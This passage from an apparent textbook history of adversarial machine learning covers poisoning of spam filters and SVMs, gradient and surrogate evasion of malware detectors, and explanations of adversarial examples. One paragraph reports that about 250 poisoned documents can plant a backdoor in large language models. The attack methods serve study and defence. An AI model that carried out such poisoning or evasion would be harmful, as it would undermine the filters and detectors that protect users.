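SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, took much less effort to poison. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) considered an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate a whole dictionary with spam, as the four-word filter did with "meeting". Careful labelling doesn't prevent this, because the messages really are spam.

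Apart from a correction for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word by comparing the share of spam that contains it, s, with the share of legitimate mail that contains it, h:

score = s / (s + h)

A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to legitimate mail. Take an invented training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, to which an attacker adds 101 messages that each contain every word in the dictionary:

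| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| agenda | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| calibration | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The attack barely affects common words, but it turns rare words from the recipient's work into strong signs of spam. Paul Graham had expected such words to protect a personal filter.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on messages from a collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron corpus. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter.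 If they turn it off, they see all the spam. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages are very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set.

An attacker who wants to stop one message can use much shorter emails. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam naming rival companies, their products and staff, so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. They simulated this with 20 target messages, 300 attack messages and a clean mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets.

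They also tested two defences. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains small filters with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary-attack message and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the attack targeting a single email, because the target email has not arrived yet and the damage may not show up on old mail.

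The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher cutoff may still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the data and used the other half to set new thresholds. The filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", which would have left users to sort most of it themselves.

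### Poisoning a support vector machine

The dictionary attack works because each word in SpamBayes has its own score, so adding a word to the attack never weakens the effect of the others. Support vector machines don't have this property. Their boundary depends only on the training points closest to it or on the wrong side of it, so a badly placed attack point may change nothing.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients to find a harmful place. The attacker wants to raise the hinge loss, the measure of error that an SVM minimises in training. For an input x with true label y, either +1 or −1, it is

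max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The attack goes as follows:

1. Copy a training point from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Calculate how the total hinge loss on a separate set of examples would respond to a small change in each feature of the point.
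4. Move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Step 3 is the difficult one because moving the point also moves the boundary. An SVM's solution changes smoothly as long as the same training points determine the boundary, so Biggio and colleagues could use a formula to calculate the effect of a small move without retraining the SVM for each feature. The formula also works for SVMs with curved boundaries.

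They tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image did much less damage. When the attack started from a 7 labelled as a 1, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

One image in 101 is about 1% of the training data, and at that rate Kearns and Li's limit makes an error of only about 1% unavoidable. Most of the damage therefore came from the SVM and its tiny training set, not from any absolute limit on learning. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, and could choose the added point's label. A spammer can't normally choose the label, since users decide what counts as spam.

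Researchers now also study poisoning of the text used to train large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The share of the data an attacker needs to poison therefore shrinks as training sets grow.

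### Training for the worst case

Other researchers tried to build classifiers that would stay accurate when inputs changed. Many used minimax methods, which minimise the largest loss that an opponent or bad luck could cause. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the designer knows only the average of each class and how its features vary together, and minimised the highest error rate that any distribution with those properties could produce. For a linear classifier, if the average score of a class is d standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, at most 1/(1 + d²) of the class can be on the wrong side. At d = 3, that is 10%. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.1% would be on the wrong side, so the guarantee is very conservative.

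In 2003, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis applied worst-case reasoning to individual inputs, assuming that each training point could be anywhere in a region around its recorded position. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) instead lets an opponent delete features by setting as many as K of them to zero in each training example. The deleted features could represent dead camera pixels or words that a spammer leaves out.

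Fifty of the 784 pixels in a digit image can be chosen in an astronomical number of ways. But the opponent doesn't need to try them all. In a linear classifier, each feature makes a separate contribution to the correct answer, so the opponent deletes the K largest contributions. If s is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss without a constant term is

max(0, 1 − y(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + s)

Globerson and Roweis turned this into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve, though it has many more variables than an ordinary SVM. Their classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM as they deleted pixels from handwritten digits. On a public spam collection, it was more accurate even with nothing deleted. On one author's mail, it was more accurate until about 20 of the 185 word features were missing, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. These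 tests deleted features at random, so they don't show how well the classifier would work against a spammer who picked the most damaging words. The method also doesn't cover spammers who add words.

To survive deletions, a classifier must not depend too much on any one feature. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, therefore capped the size of the largest weight. They give the example of a medical system trained on patients who had every test, then used on patients who missed some because of cost or technical problems. An ordinary SVM may put most of its weight on the most informative test. The cap forces the classifier to spread its weight over many tests, so one missing result does less harm. In their experiments, this method got considerably better results than Globerson and Roweis's.

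### How far a small change can move a score

Spreading the weights helps against deletion, but it can hurt against an attacker who changes every feature slightly. This follows from a short calculation for the linear classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget).

1. Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. The original input and the constant b cancel out.
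2. No δᵢ can be larger than ε in either direction, so each term is at most ε|wᵢ|.
3. The whole change is therefore at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).
4. The attacker can reach this limit by adding ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every feature with a negative weight.

The worst change raises the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and reversing the sign of each feature's change lowers it by the same amount. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change across features, the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which moves the score by ε times that absolute weight. Under an ℓ2 budget, the score can move by at most ε times the ℓ2 length of the weight vector.

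Here are two invented classifiers with five features and b = 0. The focused one has weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the spread one has weights (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every positive input is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and every negative input is the same with all the signs reversed. Both classifiers give every positive input a score of 1 and every negative input a score of −1. If 5 of 100 examples carry the wrong label, both are 95% accurate. This is what happens to a positive input under attack:

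| Attack | Score, focused weights | Score, spread weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| change every feature by up to 0.6 (ℓ∞) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| move the input a straight-line distance of 0.6 (ℓ2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| make changes that total 1.2 (ℓ1) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| delete the most useful feature | 0 | 0.75 |

Each classifier fails under an attack that the other withstands, and this difference does not show up in their accuracy on ordinary inputs. The spread classifier does worse under the ℓ∞ attack because each of its features is weaker, so it needs more total weight to reach the same score.

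### Regularisation as protection

Engineers already controlled the size of weights with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, usually to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Barreno and colleagues had proposed regularisation as a defence against poisoning in 2006, though they called their ideas about defences speculative. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that, for linear SVMs, training with this penalty is equivalent to training against a particular adversary.

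Their opponent may shift the training inputs by δ₁, …, δₘ, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. The theorem applies when no linear classifier can separate the training data without error. In that case, minimising the worst total hinge loss the opponent can cause is the same as minimising

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The penalty ‖w‖ depends on how the opponent's shifts are measured. It is the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ shifts, the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 shifts, and the ℓ2 length of the weight vector for ℓ2 shifts.

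In the proof, shifting an example raises its loss by at most the size of the shift times ‖w‖, so the opponent's whole budget can't add more than c‖w‖ to the total loss. The opponent can always add that much, because at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its loss is already above zero, so pushing it further in the wrong direction raises the loss by the full size of the push times ‖w‖.

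In the example with five features, the 5 mislabelled inputs each have a hinge loss of 2 and the others have none. Both classifiers therefore start with a total loss of 10. With c = 0.6, the totals become:

| Opponent's shifts | Penalty | Focused weights | Spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | sum of absolute weights | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 length | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight | 10.6 | 10.3 |

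Training with the first penalty would favour the focused classifier, and training with the last would favour the spread one. The ℓ2 penalty doesn't distinguish between them. An engineer's choice of penalty therefore affects which changes the classifier will resist, even if the choice is made out of habit.

Xu and colleagues argued that this also explains why regularised SVMs do well on new data. New examples resemble slightly shifted copies of the training examples, and the penalty makes the classifier robust to such shifts.

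It offers less protection against a spammer, because the opponent in the theorem has to divide one budget among all the examples. If the opponent could change every feature of all 100 examples by 0.6, the total loss would be 70 for the focused weights and 130 for the spread ones. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic, a reasonable view for measurement noise. But a spammer can disguise every message, and adversarial training of deep networks later gave each example its own budget for the same reason.

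The result is also weaker for SVMs with curved boundaries. Their kernel in effect draws a flat boundary in a different set of features, and the theorem covers shifts in those features rather than in the pixels or words an attacker can change. Xu and colleagues showed, however, that under mild conditions protection against shifts in the kernel's features gives some protection against changes to the pixels or words. With some common kernels the training data are always separable, and the penalty then gives only an upper limit on the damage. There is also no general formula for curved boundaries as simple as ε times the sum of the weights, so an attacker has to search for the worst change.

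## From support vector machines to deep networks, 2013–2016

An attacker can read the weights of a linear filter to see which words to add, but a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel has no weight for each word. According to Biggio and Roli, more and more researchers came to believe around 2010 that this made nonlinear classifiers harder to evade. A detector for malicious PDF files soon seemed to confirm this belief.

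### A PDF detector that seemed hard to fool

A PDF file is a tree of nested objects such as pages, images and scripts. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) describes a detector that lists only the paths through this tree and ignores what the objects contain. The path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file, suggests malware, while /Metadata suggests a harmless file. Each of 6,087 paths is a feature, with the value 1 if the file contains it and 0 if not. In a laboratory test, an SVM using these features caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones.

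The SVM used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how similar two files are. The similarity is 1 for identical files and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. The score of a file x is a weighted sum of its similarities to training files xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training file and −1 for a harmless one. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

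Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed the attacker knows the whole model but can only add objects to a file, since removing any might break the malware. A decision tree was trivial to fool. They found a test whose "yes" branch led to the label "harmless" and added the object it tested for. Against a linear SVM, they added copies of the object whose weight counted most towards "harmless" until the label changed. This failed against the RBF SVM, so they took the file it had most confidently labelled harmless and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The RBF SVM then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. Šrndić and Laskov give the success rate as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%.

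They admitted they had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the kernel hides the important features behind a transformation that is hard to invert.

A made-up detector whose only feature is x, the number of /Comment keywords in a file, shows another way such attacks can fail. The RBF version compares each file with a malicious training file with 2 comments and a harmless one with 10. Its score is exp(−0.1(x − 2)²) − exp(−0.1(x − 10)²) + 0.1, and the linear version's score is 1.3 − 0.2x. Both versions label a file malicious if its score is above zero.

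| /Comment keywords | Linear score | RBF score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | −0.1 | −0.22 |
| 10 | −0.7 | −0.90 |
| 16 | −1.9 | 0.07 |
| 20 | −2.7 | 0.10 |

Adding more comments always helps an attacker against the linear detector, but adding too many fails against the RBF detector. With 18 comments, the attacker's file moves past the harmless region to a point with no training files nearby, where the detector's score is just the constant 0.1. An attacker who checks the score while adding comments stops at 10.

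Biggio and Roli concluded that the 2013 attack was in effect designed for linear classifiers. That is slightly too harsh, because the copying attack would work on any model that gives fixed credit for each harmless feature. But it used the same camouflage for all 5,000 files and didn't account for how the RBF score responded to each one, so its failure revealed little about what a better attack could do.

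### Following the gradient

The better attack appeared the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its co-authors. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) pointed out that nobody has to invert the kernel. The attacker only needs to know which small change lowers the score g fastest, and the gradient supplies that for any smooth classifier. For the RBF SVM it is

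−2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Stepping against this gradient moves the file away from malicious training files and towards harmless ones. A training file's influence fades once it is far away. The attacker's problem is to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original file, d is a distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input.
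2. Take a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, move the input back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

Keyword counts are whole numbers, so for PDF files the attack instead chooses the permitted change that agrees best with the gradient.

Sometimes the gradient is no help. In the made-up detector, the RBF score is almost flat at 20 comments, so an attack starting there would have no direction to follow. A low score can also mislead an attacker who is working from an approximate copy of the detector, because in regions without training data the copy and the original may disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known harmless files:

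minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n harmless files, λ sets the weight of the density term, and h sets how far each file's influence extends. The density term steers the attack towards inputs that resemble real ones, which usually requires more changes.

They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, using counts of about 100 keywords as features. They set each detector to block 0.5% of harmless files and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords. Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. RBF SVMs resisted the attack somewhat better but failed in a similar way. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first looked much more robust, because their scores were so flat that the attack had too little gradient to follow and stopped after a few steps. With the density term, the attack evaded far more of them, so testing only the plain attack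 would have overstated their security.

The attack also worked without access to the detector's internals. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate of the same type on just 100 files, labelled by the target detector, and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of the detector. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels instead gave similar results.

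They also attacked a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the density term, the SVM labeled an altered 3 as "7" even though it hardly resembled one. With the term, the altered 3 looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Šrndić and Laskov then used the gradient attack against a working service. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) describes their tests on PDFrate, a website that rated PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 trees. A forest has no usable gradient, so they trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate. They knew 135 of the 202 features and could change 68 by inserting content that PDF readers ignore. The targets were 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, nearly all of which it had scored at 100%. After the attack, the median score was about a third, even though the surrogate had been trained on other files. With a cutoff of 50%,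 at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed.

The surrogate SVM rated every altered file as clearly harmless, while PDFrate's scores fell less far. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, similarly concludes that using a surrogate generally weakens gradient attacks but leaves them very effective. PDFrate's developers had proposed training on simulated attacks as a defence. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked only against the simulated attack, and that the detection rate fell below 10% against a different one.

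### Changes too small to see

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began as an attempt to understand what deep networks learn, not to evade them. Researchers had assumed that individual units, the numbers a network computes in each layer, stand for recognisable things, such as a loop in a handwritten digit. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units picked out equally coherent groups of images. According to Biggio and Roli, they then looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify an image as a different object, and expected it to alter the background or the object's shape.

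For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The label f jumps from one class to another, so it offers no gradient. They replaced it with the training loss, which is low when the network is confident in l:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The number c sets the penalty for changing the image. For each c, they solved the problem approximately with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They adjusted c in search of the smallest change that still produced the label l.

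The method succeeded on every image and every network tested. For AlexNet, a leading network for recognising photographs, the average change across 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. Random noise did far less damage. A digit classifier still got 51% of digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large.

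Szegedy and colleagues also ran the attack on linear classifiers. This table compares these classifiers with small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the average change (the square root of the mean squared change per pixel) that made the classifier mislabel every training digit.

| Classifier | Errors on unaltered test digits | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
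| linear, light regularisation | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| linear, medium regularisation | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| linear, heavy regularisation | 20% | 0.14 |
| network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The lightly regularised linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks, so on this task the weakness did not come from having more layers. Regularising the classifier heavily more than doubled the change needed to fool it, but nearly tripled its errors on ordinary digits.

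The altered digits also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half of MNIST. They trained network C, built like A, on the other half. Of the digits altered just enough to fool A, B misclassified 26.2% and C 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard size of 0.1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate below 3%. A and C shared no training images, so some of the weakness must come from the task or the training method.

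### The smallest change or the most confident error

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, whereas Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and searched for the lowest score within that limit. In the example with /Comment keywords, an attacker who wants the smallest change stops at 7 comments, with a score of −0.22. An attacker who can make up to eight additions continues to 10 comments and a score of −0.90. If the defender starts blocking every file that scores above −0.3, the file with 7 comments is blocked but the file with 10 still gets through.

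An attacker who works with a surrogate has even more reason to push an example well past the surrogate's boundary, because the target's boundary is never in quite the same place. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their changes, the figure rose from 5.9% to 43%, which shows how much the extra margin can matter.

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial inputs should differ as little as possible from the originals. They argue that a real attacker will use the whole budget of allowed change. They want researchers to plot accuracy against budget, because the smallest changes give only an average level of protection. That criticism is fair when researchers report just the average, but the smallest changes can also give the whole curve if an attack finds the true minimum for every input. This is because an input withstands a budget exactly when its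 nearest error lies outside that budget. Finding the smallest change is therefore a sound way to measure a model when the tester can see its internals, though it poorly imitates an attacker who can't see them.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) showed how to attack sets of trees, which had seemed the obvious defence because they have no usable gradient. Their method finds the smallest change to an input that fools the model. They proved that even finding any input with a given label can be NP-complete for such models, but the problem was much easier for trees produced by ordinary training.

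Their method turns the trees into an integer program. Take an invented detector with two trees, which adds up their outputs and calls a file harmless if the total is below zero:

- Tree A returns +2 if the file has fewer than 3 scripts, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree B returns −3 if the file has 5 or more scripts. With fewer than 5, it returns +1 if the file has no comments and −1 if it has any.

Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no: p₁ for "fewer than 3 scripts", p₂ for "fewer than 5 scripts" and p₃ for "no comments". A file with fewer than 3 scripts also has fewer than 5, so p₁ ≤ p₂. Each possible output, or leaf, gets a variable too, a₁ and a₂ for tree A and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for tree B. Further constraints allow exactly one leaf per tree and make it agree with the answers to the tests. The condition for evasion is then

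2a₁ − a₂ + b₁ − b₂ − 3b₃ < 0

and standard software looks for the cheapest solution. A malicious file with 2 scripts and no comments has these options:

| Scripts | Comments | Tree A | Tree B | Total | Objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 3 |

No single addition is enough, and the cheapest way through is to add one script and one comment.

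Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to random forests and boosted trees, each of which is trained to correct the errors of earlier trees. On a handwritten-digit task, they compared the smallest changes needed to fool these models, logistic regression, an RBF SVM, a three-layer network and a set of linear classifiers. The tree models were as accurate as the others but consistently the easiest to fool, whether the changes were measured by ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Retraining the boosted trees on more than 11 million adversarial inputs made them the most robust model in the comparison, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

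In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how well adversarial inputs transfer between different kinds of model. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, then tested each model on digits altered to fool the others. Digits made to fool logistic regression also fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable overall, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the deep network was the least, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

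These changes were much larger than those of Szegedy and colleagues. Most of the attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which here shifted pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The transfer rates don't separate the effect of a shared weakness from the damage any change of that size would do. They also understate what an attacker could do with direct access to the network. Still, they don't support the idea that deep networks are unusually easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues also trained a logistic regression surrogate with just 800 queries to Amazon's and Google's commercial classifiers. The resulting inputs fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

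A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it, without fitting a boundary in training. Papernot and colleagues found it fairly resistant to inputs made against other kinds of model, but it can still be attacked directly. With k = 1, the label changes as soon as the nearest example belongs to another class, so an attacker can move the input towards such an example. A single mislabelled training example also causes errors on inputs near it. A larger k lets the other neighbours outvote the mislabelled example, but near the border between two classes a small move can still change the majority.

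### Did the field begin in 2004 or 2014?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, appeared online in December 2013, and many later researchers date the subject from its conference publication in 2014. Biggio and Roli date it from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their spam game. They point out that the field had its own workshop in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that an annual workshop on AI and security was held for the tenth time in 2017. They also complain that deep-network researchers rediscovered methods already in use, including surrogates and repeated gradient steps within a budget. None of the 13 references in the paper by Szegedy and colleagues is about evading spam filters or malware detectors, which supports this complaint.

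Biggio and Roli did much of the earlier work themselves, so they are not neutral. They overstate their 2013 experiment by crediting it with the first adversarial digits against nonlinear classifiers. The digit classifier was a linear SVM, and their nonlinear results were for PDF files.

Credit for discovering transfer is also disputed. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by Ian Goodfellow, credits Szegedy and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow himself. Biggio and Roli claim the discovery for the PDF attack. That attack transferred, but only to a detector of the same type as the surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between networks that had different structures or were trained on separate data.

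Biggio and Roli are right that people were deliberately fooling learned classifiers, and studying how to do it efficiently, long before 2014. But the earlier targets were mostly detectors that someone had an obvious reason to evade, and the attackers' changes were often easy to see. A spammer, for example, could add visible words as long as the advertisement stayed readable. Szegedy and colleagues found that practically every image they tried had a nearly identical version that the network misclassified. Their networks were then among the best at recognising photographs, and nobody was known to be attacking them. Researchers had previously assumed that a good image classifier would give nearly identical pictures the same label.

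## Why small changes fool learned classifiers: explanations since 2014

### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. Other researchers had suspected that they were too nonlinear after Szegedy and colleagues published their altered photographs. If each of d inputs can change by at most ε, a linear score can shift by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmd, where m is the weights' average absolute value, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs.

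Random noise does much less. Suppose all the weights have size m and each input moves up or down by ε at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√d. Here are both shifts for ε = 0.01 and m = 1:

| Input | d | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-word message | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |
| handwritten digit | 784 | 7.8 | 0.28 | 28 |
| small colour image | 3,072 | 31 | 0.55 | 55 |
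| photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,505 | 3.9 | 388 |

The table doesn't show that evidence for the right answer also adds up with more pixels, so the score of an unaltered image may grow as fast as the aligned shift. The attack succeeds only if each pixel contributes less evidence than a change of ε can cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the training loss. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network misclassified 89.4%. The method finds the worst change for a two-class linear model but only approximates it for a network, so the network's lower error rate doesn't prove that it was more robust.

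The account also explains transfer, where a change that fools one model also fools another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. When the network and the linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

An RBF network, whose scores drop for unfamiliar inputs, still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for the theory that linearity causes the vulnerability, though they could not train deeper RBF networks that both resisted attack and fitted the data. Decision trees contain nothing linear, yet Kantchelian and colleagues found them the easiest models to fool. Linearity is therefore enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but it can't be the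 only cause.

Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its altered version crosses many of these regions, more than a random path does, and concludes that the linear explanation is false. This result rules out a strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. But an attacker only needs the score to keep moving in the intended direction, which can happen even when the path crosses many borders.

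### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a cause that did not depend on the model. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

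Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even a patch that covers 1% of the surface therefore has to extend nearly that far, which puts it near most other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, whatever the model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z / √d

where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share of a bell curve equal to the error rate. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double it, the error rate has to fall to about one in a million.

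This limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors. A simpler network, well suited to spheres, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors in 20 million random tests but still had adversarial inputs.

Geometry alone does not force a classifier's errors to lie as close to MNIST's images of handwritten digits as they do in an ordinary network. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of 1.3.

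Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel between 0 and 1. Take a class that covers no more than half the cube according to the classifier. The share of its images that the classifier either mislabels or can be made to mislabel by an ℓ2 change of ε is at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

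U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over the cube. If a class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 99.9% of its images are no more than 1 away from an error. For comparison, opposite corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 55 apart.

Natural images are far from evenly distributed, since neighbouring pixels usually match, so the density bound U may be enormous and the resulting limit on robustness meaningless. To separate the effect of image size from that of complexity, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest change able to defeat every possible classifier grows in proportion to the ℓ2 length of the image, so enlarging a picture does not make the task fundamentally less robust. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than classifiers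 for digits enlarged to about the same number of pixels, which they attributed to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

These limits apply equally to trees, nearest neighbours and people, which weakens them as an explanation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) raised this objection to a similar theorem, arguing that a limit that covers human vision cannot explain why people still recognise the altered images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Geometry can still explain some adversarial examples without reference to the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses related geometry to prove that image networks with random weights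 have adversarial examples before any training.

### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that training sets large enough for accuracy may be too small for robustness. In their Gaussian model, each input is a list of d numbers. It equals θ for one class and −θ for the other, with bell-curve noise added to every number. The learner has to estimate θ.

In an invented example, d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each number in an input by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

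| Training examples | Typical score | Largest shift | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

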